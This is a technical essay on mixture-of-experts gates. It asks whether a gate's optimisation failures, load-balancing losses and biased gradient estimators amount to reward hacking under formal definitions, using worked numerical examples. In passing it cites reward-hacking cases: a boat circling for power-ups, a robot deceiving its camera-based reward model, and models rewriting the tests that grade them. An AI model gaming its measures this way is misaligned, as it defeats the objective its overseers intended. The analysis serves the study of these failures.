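# Whether optimisation failures of internal gates count as proxy optimisation or reward hacking

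## What an internal gate is and how it can miss the objective it is trained on

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning system that divides its work among several trained parts called experts, each usually a small neural network. Another network, the gate (many papers call it the router), determines which experts handle each input and how much each one counts. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) tested this arrangement on a vowel-recognition task with four or eight very simple experts. Builders of large language models now use it to save computation. The models in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) had up to 137 billion parameters, but only a handful of experts ran on any one input. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) trained smaller models from scratch, in which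 each gate selects six of 64 experts for every token (a word or piece of a word).

In the simplest case, the designers choose a single function J, either an expected reward or a negative loss, and train the whole system to increase it. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, trained the gate and the experts simultaneously on the same function, and most later work has done the same. A gate can still end up making choices that are poor as measured by J, even though the designers gave it no other objective.

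### One gate and three experts

Three experts are enough to see how this works. An input x arrives, and the system should produce the target y. The gate multiplies x by its trained weights to get a score $z_i$ for each expert, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

The three probabilities are positive and sum to one. $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert i. In an invented example, the experts output 2, 6 and 10 for one input, the right answer is 5, and the gate's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

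Under soft weighting all three experts run and the system blends their outputs:

$$\hat{y} = p_1E_1(x) + p_2E_2(x) + p_3E_3(x)$$

Here the blend is 4.8 and the squared error is 0.04. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) uses this form to study mathematically how a gate's probabilities concentrate on a few experts.

A sampling gate instead draws one expert at random, expert i with probability $p_i$, and the system's output is that expert's answer and nothing else. The loss that matters is then an average over the possible draws:

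$$p_1(y-E_1(x))^2 + p_2(y-E_2(x))^2 + p_3(y-E_3(x))^2$$

With the same numbers, this comes to 9.8, because the system gives the answer 2 in half of cases and the answer 10 in a fifth of cases.

Top-k selection, the usual choice in language models, keeps the k experts with the highest scores and drops the rest. In the version of Shazeer and colleagues the softmax runs over the survivors only. If T is the set of survivors,

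$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i \in T} \tilde{p}_i E_i(x), \qquad \tilde{p}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{z_j}}$$

For k = 2, the first two experts survive with weights 0.625 and 0.375, the output is 3.5, and the squared error is 2.25. For k = 1, the only surviving expert gets weight 1 whatever its score, so a small change to the gate's parameters doesn't change the output, and the gate gets no gradient. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) and *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) avoid this by multiplying the chosen expert's output by its probability from the full softmax.

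The same gate with the same experts has now scored 0.04, 9.8 and 2.25 on the same input, depending on the selection rule. That rule is part of J, so saying that a gate does badly on J means little until the rule is specified. The rule also affects what the experts learn. Jacobs and colleagues observed that a loss on the blend makes each expert cancel the error the others leave, so many experts work on every case, while a loss on a single drawn expert trains each one to produce the whole answer and tends to leave one expert per case.

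In practice, J is not always the only function used in training. Many builders add a term that penalises uneven use of the experts, so the system trains on the language-modelling loss plus a multiple of a balancing loss. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) considers rewarding the gate with the negative of the experts' loss, which gives the gate and the experts the same objective, but reports that a simple reward of plus or minus one for a right or wrong answer worked better in experiments. In both cases, somebody wrote down the second function. The harder case is a gate that fails on J when nobody wrote down another function.

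### How a gate learns

The gradient of J for the gate is the direction in which changing the gate's weights raises J fastest, and training takes many small steps in that direction. Jacobs and colleagues explain that, with a sampling gate, an expert gains if its error on a case is below the weighted average of all the errors and loses if it is above. In the example the average is 9.8, so the scores of the first expert (error 9) and the second (error 1) go up and the score of the third (error 25) goes down. With soft weighting on the same numbers, the blend of 4.8 is slightly too low, so the score of the third expert, whose output is 10, goes up and the first expert's score goes down. Changing only the selection rule has reversed the direction for two of the three experts.

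Training uses an estimate of the gradient, never the exact value, computed from a batch of inputs and, where the gate selects, from the experts that ran. Errors in the estimates tend to cancel over many steps if the estimates are right on average, but they add up if the estimates are consistently off in one direction, which is called estimator bias. When the gate selects only the top k experts for a token, the others contribute nothing to the output, so the gate's weights for them get no gradient from that token, as Ahrac and colleagues point out. Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training*, blame such sparse updates for unstable training and weaker models.

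A local optimum is a setting of the gate's weights from which no small change raises J, although some distant setting would score higher. The gradient there is zero, so gradient steps no longer change the weights. Exploration means running experts that the gate currently scores low to find out how well they perform. A sampling gate explores on its own as long as none of its probabilities gets close to zero, but a top-k gate does not, so Chen and colleagues follow common practice and add random noise to the scores before selection.

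A gate can therefore miss J in at least three ways. First, its gradient estimate may be biased. Rosenbaum and colleagues found this bias when they compared exact gradients with those from Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the random draw of an expert with a smooth approximation. Second, the gate may get stuck in a local optimum. In their example, data are scattered along two different lines, and the gate sends every point to the expert that started out closest, so it never separates the lines. Third, the gate may explore too little and drop an expert that starts badly before it has had the training that would have made it the best of the three. The second and third causes are hard to tell apart in real systems. When a gate collapses, sending nearly everything to one or two experts, Rosenbaum and colleagues call this both a local optimum and a failure of exploration in the same passage.

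### Why the gate's problem moves

So far the experts have stood still. In joint training they do not. Which expert is best for an input depends on how good each expert has become, and that depends on the inputs each has trained on, which the gate selected. Xu and colleagues write the dependence out for a soft gate and a squared loss. They treat each expert's output as a freely trainable vector, which then changes at the rate

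$$\frac{dE_i}{dt} = -\eta \, p_i \, (\hat{y} - y)$$

where η is the experts' learning speed relative to the gate's. The gate's own probability $p_i$ stands on the right-hand side. With the probabilities of the example, the first expert learns two and a half times as fast as the third, and an expert whose probability has fallen to 0.001 hardly learns at all. The matching equation for the gate contains the experts' outputs, so each step on one side alters the problem on the other.

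This loop can help experts specialise. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) describe how gradient descent raises the share of experts that do better than average on a case and improves each expert on the cases where its share is already high. By the end of training, their gate gave nearly all the weight to one expert on each case, and different experts handled different kinds of vowel or speaker. Shazeer and colleagues saw the same loop fail. Favoured experts trained faster, so the gate selected them more, until the same few got large weights on every input.

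The start of training is the worst time for the gate, because the experts are still random and ranking them carries no information. Rosenbaum and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and report that some networks never perform above chance because of it.

The moving target also makes "a bad choice" ambiguous. Let the objective be J(θ, φ), where θ is the gate's weights and φ is the experts' weights. A gate can have the best θ for the present φ even though a different gate with differently trained experts would score far higher. Rosenbaum and colleagues grant that a collapsed gate's ranking of the experts may be correct at the time, but that the gate has no information about how good the neglected experts could become. Calling such a gate's choice bad compares it with a combination of gate and experts that training never reached. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the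 gate's current ranking is wrong.

A model can also score well with a poor gate. The blog post *Peculiarities of Mixture-of-Expert Optimization* remarks that many mixture-of-experts models perform well with badly trained or even random gates, because the experts adapt to whatever inputs they get. A decent value of J is therefore weak evidence that the gate is good. The fault is more likely to show when the experts can no longer adapt because someone has frozen them or moved them into another system.

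### Wrong objective or poor search

Suppose a gate's choices do badly on J, although nobody gave it another goal. The training method may have replaced J with some other quantity, which the gate is increasing well. That would look much like reward hacking, in which a system does well on the measure in use and badly on the objective the measure stood for. Alternatively, training may have optimised only J but stopped before reaching a high value.

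Researchers who train gates have offered two diagnoses, failed optimisation and a wrong objective. Rosenbaum and colleagues mostly discuss local optima and exploration. The blogger asks whether the gate is "optimizing the wrong objective entirely". Standard training averages the experts' outputs and then computes one loss, but the blogger argues that a gate that has to select should be judged by the average of the losses its selections produce. The 0.04 and the 9.8 above illustrate the difference between these two calculations. Describing either diagnosis as reward hacking is a further inference, and it depends on how one defines a proxy.

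The answer affects what an engineer should do next. If the objective is wrong, optimising it better won't fix the gate, and the engineer needs to change the objective. The blog post describes one such change, Router Policy Optimization, which scores actual selections of experts by the loss they produce and learns the weighting separately. It did better than standard training when the experts were frozen, but brought no improvement in training a GPT-2 model on a set of short stories. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also changes the objective, adding a term that ties the gate's decisions to what the experts can do.

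If the search is at fault, J can stay as it is. Rosenbaum and colleagues slow the gate's learning early in training, or recommend ordering the training data from simple to complex where the data allow it, but they say that neither remedy works in every case. An engineer who mistakes a poor search for a wrong objective and adds a loss term to fix it gives the gate a second objective to optimise. Such terms can have side effects. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how they balanced the load. With the usual balancing loss, the gate's weight vectors for different experts were nearly three times as similar to one another as with a method that sent no balancing gradient to the gate.

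## What reward hacking and proxy optimisation require

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent follows a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state) and a reward function scores the results. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), compare two reward functions, usually a proxy and the true reward it stands for. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of policy π under the two functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

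$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ then raises the first total and lowers the second. If the set contains no such policies, the pair of reward functions is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues don't discuss gates, but a sampling gate with frozen experts fits their terms well enough if we treat the inputs as states, the experts as actions and the softmax probabilities as the policy.

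### The cleaning robot

Their worked example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans. The owner cares about the rooms equally, so the true rewards are [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the designer uses a proxy that rewards only the attic, [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both reward functions, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. A robot that switches from the second plan to the first gains proxy reward but loses true reward, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

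Leaving a room out of the proxy is not always harmful. With a proxy of [1, 1, 0], the kitchen still earns nothing, but the two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. Coarse weights can be harmless too. If the true rewards are [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1], any two rooms are worth more than any single room under both. But if the kitchen's true value is 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (2) above the kitchen alone (1), while their true values are 2.5 and 3.

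All of these plans are deterministic. If the robot may also act at random, even the harmless proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. A robot that cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any set of policies that contains an open region, in which every action probability can move a little in either direction. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open region, and so does the set of policies that come close to the best proxy reward. The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action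 in each state. If two such sums increase in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

Finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight deterministic plans, allow more unhackable pairs of rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the second theorem of Skalse and colleagues with a correction. In the corrected version, every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner that orders the policies differently, provided the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line. This condition matters because, with only two policies for example, a second reward can only rank them the same way, reverse their order or rank them equally.

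For a sampling gate, the theorem suggests that a second reward for its choices will almost always conflict with J somewhere, unless that reward is equivalent to J. This extends the theorem and assumes that the gate can adjust its probabilities for each input separately, which a small gate with shared weights can do only roughly. Still, a second quantity that could conflict with J is easy to find, so finding one proves little.

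### Falling short, and optimising badly

If both reward functions are J, hackability would require J(π) to be both lower and higher than J(π′), which is impossible. J paired with itself is therefore never hackable, whatever the environment and however bad the gate. A gate that gets stuck partway through maximising J has failed to optimise it, but that alone is not reward hacking. Anyone who calls the failure reward hacking has to identify a second objective that differs from J.

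The gate's poor optimisation, on the other hand, does not rule out reward hacking. By "optimising", Skalse and colleagues mean running a search, such as gradient descent, that tends to move towards higher proxy reward. The search need not reach even a local optimum. They list well-known cases of reward hacking, including a boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of racing and a robot that tricked its reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp, and note that "not all of these examples correspond to optimal behavior according to the proxy".

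Other definitions do depend on the optimum. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if the policy that is optimal under the proxy is suboptimal under the true reward. The robot example shows that the two tests can give different results. With true rewards [1, 1.5, 3] and proxy [1, 1, 1], the best plan under either is to clean all three rooms, so the proxy is not misspecified by this definition. But a half-trained robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises its proxy reward from 1 to 2 and lowers its true reward from 3 to 2.5. The harm here occurs only when the optimiser is too weak to reach the best plan, so a gate's distance from any optimum doesn't rule out reward hacking.

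Skalse and colleagues also write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never find the policies on which the proxy and true rewards disagree. Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which optimising the proxy is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

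### Narrow and broad usage

Researchers also use the term "reward hacking" less formally, in different senses. In the narrow usage, an agent exploits a flaw in a stated reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as exploiting a loophole instead of solving the task, and gives the example of a drone that earns its coverage reward by hovering near users while dangerously draining its battery. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) refers to flaws, ambiguities and unintended shortcuts, and lists "proxy optimization", the pursuit of a poorly correlated metric, as one of six categories. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by learning systems. They distinguish systems that gamed the training signal from systems that broke constraints the developers believed the environment enforced.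 All of these accounts require the behaviour to depart from what the designer intended.

The broad usage covers any optimisation of a stand-in quantity. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth uses "proxy failure" for cases where maximising a proxy eventually lowers what matters, and applies the term to people and institutions as well as machines. For example, a university department that maximises its publication count floods journals with variations of the same paper. Neth distinguishes proxies that ignore some of what matters (the robot's [1, 0, 0]), proxies with a simpler formula (its [1, 1, 1]) and proxies that are merely correlated with what matters. Skalse and colleagues also lean towards the broad usage when they include universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look selective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) applies "reward hacking"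 whether the optimisation acts on weights, selection or prompts, so the optimiser need not be an agent in training.

Many published cases fall somewhere in between. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) starts from a narrow definition, in which a policy exploits omissions or artifacts in a measured objective, but also counts under-investment in unmeasured qualities as one of the mechanisms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts cases by whether the exploit occurs in surface features such as length and politeness, in the evaluator, or in the environment, where a model may rewrite the tests that grade it. A language model that writes longer answers because its reward model gives them higher scores has found a loophole only in a weak sense, because training pushed its weights towards whatever the reward model scored highly. If a gate hacks its reward at all, it most likely does so in this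 way.

### Three conditions

The following checklist is an inference from the formal definition and the broad usage. None of the works cited here states it for gates.

1. A second quantity exists. Someone can define it without looking at where training ended, and some change to the gate raises it while lowering J.
2. The training process climbs that quantity, whether or not it gets anywhere near the top.
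3. The climb costs J.

The formal definition supplies only the first condition. The quantity being maximised must also be defined independently of where the gate ends up. Otherwise, one could name "closeness to that point" as the quantity, and every failed search would count as successful optimisation of something else. No designer wrote down a second quantity for gates, so the hardest part of the question about them is whether a biased gradient estimate can supply one that is independently defined.

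The third condition needs a point of comparison. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares successive training steps and looks for one where the proxy goes up and J goes down. Such a step is a clear warning sign, but the paper says this test isn't an exhaustive definition, since an exploit may be there from the start or leave task quality unchanged.

A test for falling J can miss a shortfall caused by optimising a proxy, as a small model of Neth's shows. The true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Resources limit the choice to points with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and neither quantity below zero. Maximising the proxy, happiness alone, leads to about (4.25, 0), with a true value of 4.25. That is a loss from a start at (3, 3), worth 6, but a gain from a start at (2, 2), worth 4. In both cases, pursuing the true value would have led to about 6.64, so optimising the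 proxy left the true value about 2.4 lower than it could have been.

Comparing the gate with the best possible J would be too strict, because every imperfect search would fail that test. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly object that alignment theory often measures agents against the optimum and so can't tell a merely suboptimal agent from a harmful one. Their preferred threshold for harm is the value attained if nobody deploys the agent. For a gate, the fairest comparison is with the same system trained for the same time without the second quantity. If J is higher in that system, optimising the second quantity has lowered J.

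### A gate trained to spread its load

The clearest positive case is the load-balancing loss, the added penalty on uneven use of the experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) both give its common form. With N experts, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

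$f_i$ is the fraction of the batch that went to expert i, $P_i$ is the gate's average probability for expert i over the batch, and α sets the strength. If the gate spreads tokens and probability evenly across the N experts, N times the sum equals 1. If it sends every token to one expert with probability 1, N times the sum equals N.

The fractions $f_i$ are counts and have no gradient, so training acts only through the probabilities. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, work out what this does to the gate's score $z_{kj}$ for expert k on token j:

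$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial z_{kj}} = \frac{\alpha}{T}\, s_{kj}\,(\bar{e}_j - e_k)$$

$L_{\text{bal}}$ is the balancing term including α, T is the number of tokens and $s_{kj}$ is the gate's probability for the expert. The number $e_k$ is the expert's shortfall from an even share. It is 1 if the expert received nothing, 0 if it received exactly its share and negative if it is overloaded. The bar marks the average shortfall, weighted by the gate's probabilities for that token. Gradient descent moves the score against this gradient, so the score rises for experts whose shortfall is above this average. The expression contains no task error, so an idle expert's score for a token rises however badly the expert would handle that token.

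Hou and Yurtsever also describe the gate as settling where the balancing gradient and the language-modelling gradient cancel, though neither need be zero. Some imbalance remains, and it shrinks as α grows. More importantly for the question about gates, a gate held in place by two opposing gradients is not at a local optimum of J, since a small step could still raise J. The gate stays where it is because that step would lower the sum that training optimises.

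The earlier example of a sampling gate with three experts illustrates the conflict. If every input in a large batch is like the one in that example, where the experts' squared errors were 9, 1 and 25, the gate on average sends each expert a share of the batch equal to its probability of choosing that expert.

| Gate's probabilities | Task loss | Balancing term before α |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
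| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 9.8 | 1.14 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 11.67 | 1 |

Further down the table the load gets more even and the task loss gets worse, so the first condition holds. The theorem on stochastic policies doesn't apply to this term, because the term depends on the whole batch and not on single choices, but the comparison in the definition still works. How much the conflict matters depends on the strength α. At α = 0.01 the total loss is 1.03 for the first gate and 11.68 for the last, so training still strongly favours the one good expert. The even gate has the lower total only when α exceeds about 5.3.

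The second condition holds by construction, because gradient descent optimises the sum, which includes the balancing term. The term also reduced imbalance in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025), where a measure of imbalance on the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite settled at 2.48 with the term and at 6.14 without it.

### What even use costs

Whether the third condition is met depends heavily on α. Hou and Yurtsever trained language models with 2.25 billion parameters from scratch on about a billion tokens, switching the data to computer code halfway through. In the setup with 64 experts and books as the initial data, training without a balancing loss left the busiest expert with about seven times an even share, and 16 per cent of experts received almost nothing. With the loss at α = 0.01, the busiest expert had a little over twice an even share and hardly any expert was idle. Perplexity,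 a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 3.30 without balancing and 3.29 with it, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On this evidence, a mild balancing loss meets the first two conditions but not the third.

When they varied α in the same setup, the load was most even at 0.1, the largest value they tried, but perplexity was lowest at 0.0001, where 16 per cent of experts were still idle. Most engineers would call that gate partly collapsed. These were short training runs, and idle experts may do more harm in longer ones. But an uneven gate can still do well as measured by J, and anyone who diagnoses a failure from the load alone is using a second objective.

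Balancing hurts performance when α is large. Hou and Yurtsever further trained OLMoE, a released model with seven billion parameters, on code with balancing losses of increasing strength. As α went from 0.01 to 4, the overload of the busiest expert fell from 4.43 times its even share to 0.23 times, and perplexity on code rose from 2.19 to 2.29. They ran each setting only once, but perplexity rose with every increase in α. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge outside the training objective, also fell from 0.49 to 0.41.

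Whether the balancing loss appears harmful depends on the comparison. The model's perplexity on code was 2.40 before this training, and even the most heavily balanced version improved on J, so a test that requires J to fall would not detect a problem. But that version did clearly worse than the same training without a balancing loss, which reached 2.19.

A loss of specialisation reduces J only if the specialisation was contributing to J. Hou and Yurtsever measured how much the choice of expert reveals about the kind of text, on a scale where complete separation of the seven kinds would give 1.95. After training on code, the result was 0.137 without balancing and 0.110 with the balancing loss at α = 0.01, but both models had a perplexity of 2.19 on code.

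Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, built a test where it does. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, and compared the learned gates with a hand-made one that reserved four of the 32 experts for each language and left ambiguous tokens free. The hand-made gate beat every learned gate they tried. When the balancing loss applied within each text sequence, strengthening it made expert use more even but reduced specialisation, in a nearly linear trade-off. When it applied across many sequences, the gate could achieve much more of both, and the models with the better combinations also had lower validation loss. Small models trained on an ordinary mix of data showed no such link.

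Falke and colleagues then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of that ordinary mix, balancing expert use over 4, 16 or 64 sequences at the same strength. All the models used their experts about equally evenly, but those balanced over more sequences had clearly lower validation loss. Much of the increase in loss from enforcing even use therefore comes from enforcing it over too few sequences.

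Some developers balance the load across experts without adding a balancing term to the gate's gradient. They add an offset to each expert's score during selection, raising it for neglected experts and lowering it for busy ones. Hou and Yurtsever tested this method too, and found that removing the offsets after training lowered perplexity and brought back most of the imbalance. The checklist gives different results for different parts of this system. The rule that adjusts the offsets optimises a second quantity and makes the selections worse for the task, but the gate's weights are trained only on the task loss.

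### Whether a known trade-off is hacking

A gate trained with a strong balancing loss meets all three conditions. It is less clear whether this is reward hacking, because the engineer chose the balancing term, can measure how much it harms performance and may be willing to accept that harm.

The formal definition does not refer to what the designer knows. The gate would have learned the same weights if a colleague had added the balancing term without telling the engineer. What the engineer knew is therefore irrelevant to predicting or repairing the gate's behaviour, which supports the broad usage.

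But the engineer's aims do affect which objective counts as the true one. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* points out that the loss is meant both to prevent collapse, which is a means to a better J, and to keep the hardware evenly busy, which has nothing to do with J. An engineer who cares about speed as well as accuracy wants something closer to the sum than to J. By that standard, J alone would be the proxy, and a gate that gives up a little accuracy for an even load is doing what the engineer wants.

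It seems best, then, to call a deliberate trade-off proxy optimisation relative to J and to keep "reward hacking" for harms that nobody accepted. Balancing load within small batches comes closer to reward hacking. Falke and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that many public training frameworks balance by default over the tokens on one device, often a single sequence. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) argues that this pushes the gate towards uniform use inside each small batch, which hurts performance and prevents specialisation. A builder who wanted an even load over the whole of training, but got it within each sequence, did not accept those harms. Even so, the gate exploited nothing, because it followed a balancing term that was stricter than the builder realised.

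The balancing term does contain something like a loophole. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes that balanced routing does not minimise it. In an invented example with three experts and top-1 selection, the gate's probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 on 80 per cent of tokens, so it picks the first expert by a narrow margin. On the rest, it gives the second expert a probability of 1. The third expert receives no tokens, yet the term comes to 0.93, below the value of 1 for a perfectly even load. A gate that settled there would be hacking in the narrow sense, because it would lower the term without evening out the load. It would probably not settle there, because the next gradient steps would lower the first expert's score on the tokens where its lead is smallest.

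## Biased gradient estimates: when the bias creates a second objective and when it does not

A biased gradient estimate can give the gate an update that differs on average from the gradient of J. Sometimes that update is the gradient of another function, which gives the gate a second objective that nobody chose. Unlike a balancing loss, this objective is not written in the training code, so it takes some work to find out whether it exists. Researchers also speak of bias when the update is the exact gradient of J but lacks information about the experts the gate left out, and when the update is not the gradient of any function. None of the works cited below sorts router training into these three cases. This classification is inferred from results on mixtures of experts and on reinforcement learning in general.

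### The loss of the average

*Peculiarities of Mixture-of-Expert Optimization* describes a router trained on the wrong objective, the loss of the blended output, instead of the average loss of single selections. The post points out that routing with frozen experts is a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees an input, picks an option and receives a reward for that option alone, so the average loss is the one to minimise. The two losses are the same only if everything after the blending is linear.

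An invented example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. The target is 0, three frozen experts output +1, −1 and 0.5, and the loss is the squared error. A gate that always chooses the third expert has a loss of 0.25, the lowest possible for a system that runs one expert at a time. But a gate trained on the blend can do better by its own measure, since it reaches a loss of 0 whenever

$$p_1 - p_2 + 0.5\,p_3 = 0$$

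Because the probabilities sum to one, this equation implies that $p_3$ is at most 2/3. When the system draws one expert, the average loss is $1 - 0.75\,p_3$, so every gate with a perfect blend has an average loss between 0.5 and 1.

| Gate's probabilities | Loss of the blend | Average loss of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

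Moving from the first row to the second lowers the blended loss but doubles the average loss, so the two objectives are a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

Training on the blended loss also leads towards the bad gates. Starting from equal probabilities, small gradient steps take the gate to roughly 0.27, 0.43 and 0.30. The blended loss falls from 0.03 to 0, while the average loss rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. If the finished system runs only the expert with the highest score, it runs the second one and has a loss of 1. The same gate trained on the average loss would have moved towards the third expert and a loss of 0.25. All three conditions of the checklist hold: the second quantity can be written down before training starts, training optimises it, and J ends up worse than it would after training without that quantity.

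An identity that Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, take from the theory of ensembles pins down where the two objectives part ways:

$$(\hat{y}-y)^2 = \sum_i p_i\,(E_i-y)^2 \;-\; \sum_i p_i\,(E_i-\hat{y})^2$$

The blended loss equals the experts' average loss minus their disagreement, which is their average squared distance from the blend. A gate can therefore lower the blended loss either by selecting accurate experts or by selecting experts that disagree, so that their errors cancel. In the second row of the table, the average loss and the disagreement are both 0.5, so the blended loss is 0. If the system later runs one expert at a time, the errors no longer cancel and it is left with the average loss.

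A system that continues to blend its experts' outputs keeps the benefit, and its blended loss is J. Veselý and Jitaru tested this case with small networks on two image-classification and two regression tasks, blending the outputs throughout. In 100 randomly chosen configurations, they trained the gates once on the full blended loss and once on the average loss alone. Both times, they kept the disagreement term out of the experts' training. Gates trained on the blended loss did about 5 per cent better on three of the four tasks. But the gain seems to have come mainly from experts that were individually more accurate, and because the experts trained along with the gates, the result doesn't isolate the effect of better routing.

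Either of the two losses can be treated as the objective, with the other as its proxy. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, call the blended loss over all experts the "true objective" and treat the average loss over randomly drawn sets of experts as a surrogate for it. If the loss is convex and the sets' outputs average to the full blend, the surrogate is never lower than the blended loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the blended loss. The blogger ranks the two the other way round. Neither ranking is wrong, because the proxy is whichever loss doesn't match how the finished system runs its experts.

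### A remedy that worked only with frozen experts

The blogger's remedy, Router Policy Optimization, treats routing as a bandit problem, with the loss of the actual selection as the reward. Training alternates between parts to keep learning to route separate from specialising the experts. In two-dimensional problems with frozen vectors as experts, the method found combinations that standard training missed, and a small language model trained on Shakespeare converged much faster with it. But it gave no gain on TinyStories, the data set of short stories mentioned earlier.

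The failure on TinyStories has at least two possible explanations, which the post doesn't test against each other. The experts were still learning and may have compensated for a poor gate. There may also have been little mismatch between training and use to correct. An ordinary top-k language model blends its selected experts in both, so the training loss is computed on the same blend that the finished model uses. The surrogate in the worked example arises when training blends the experts but the finished system doesn't.

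### Training on mixtures, running on single choices

Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, studied that situation in networks where each node must choose one of 16 logic operations, such as AND or XOR. The operations are like frozen experts because they have no weights to train. Kim compared four ways of training the choice. The output was either a weighted mixture of all 16 operations or a single selected operation, and each kind was trained with and without Gumbel noise.

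If one adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the highest total, each option wins with exactly its softmax probability. Picking a winner has no useful derivative, so the Gumbel-softmax estimator replaces the pick with a softmax of the noisy scores divided by a temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the weights concentrate on one option. A straight-through estimator makes the hard pick when computing the output, but computes the gradient as if the output had been the soft mixture. Both estimators are biased because they differentiate a different function from the one the sampling gate is meant to optimise.

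Kim measured the accuracy of each network in its training mode and subtracted its accuracy when every node ran only its top-scoring operation. On a black-and-white version of MNIST, the gap peaked with six layers and the highest temperature tried, at 24 percentage points for plain mixtures and 40 for mixtures with Gumbel noise. Straight-through training without noise had no gap at any temperature because it uses the same hard choice during and after training. Kim attributes the gap to hedging, since a mixture can reach a low loss by spreading its weight over options none of which does well alone.

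These gaps are peaks, however, and by the end of training they had shrunk to 0.6 and 2.1 points. At a temperature of 1, the plain mixture's gap never exceeded 0.1. When no noise was added, the nodes mostly settled on one operation without being forced to. A second objective that can conflict with J therefore did real damage in the middle of training but much less by the end, which fits the warning of Skalse and colleagues that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking.

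A zero gap also doesn't mean that the gate's choice is good. Suppose a straight-through gate has experts that output +1, −1 and 0.5, and it starts out favouring the third. Its output of 0.5 is too high. The soft gradient is computed as if more weight on the second expert would lower the output, so that expert's score rises until it wins. The output is then −1, which is too low by twice as much, and the updates reverse at double strength. With small steps, the gate ends up switching between the two, running the third expert about two thirds of the time. Its outputs average 0 over time and its average loss is 0.5, just like the hedging gate in the second row of the table. The gate is therefore hedging across steps, although it can't hedge within a single step. Kim's setting was easier, and straight-through training without noise kept at least 97 per cent accuracy on MNIST at every temperature.

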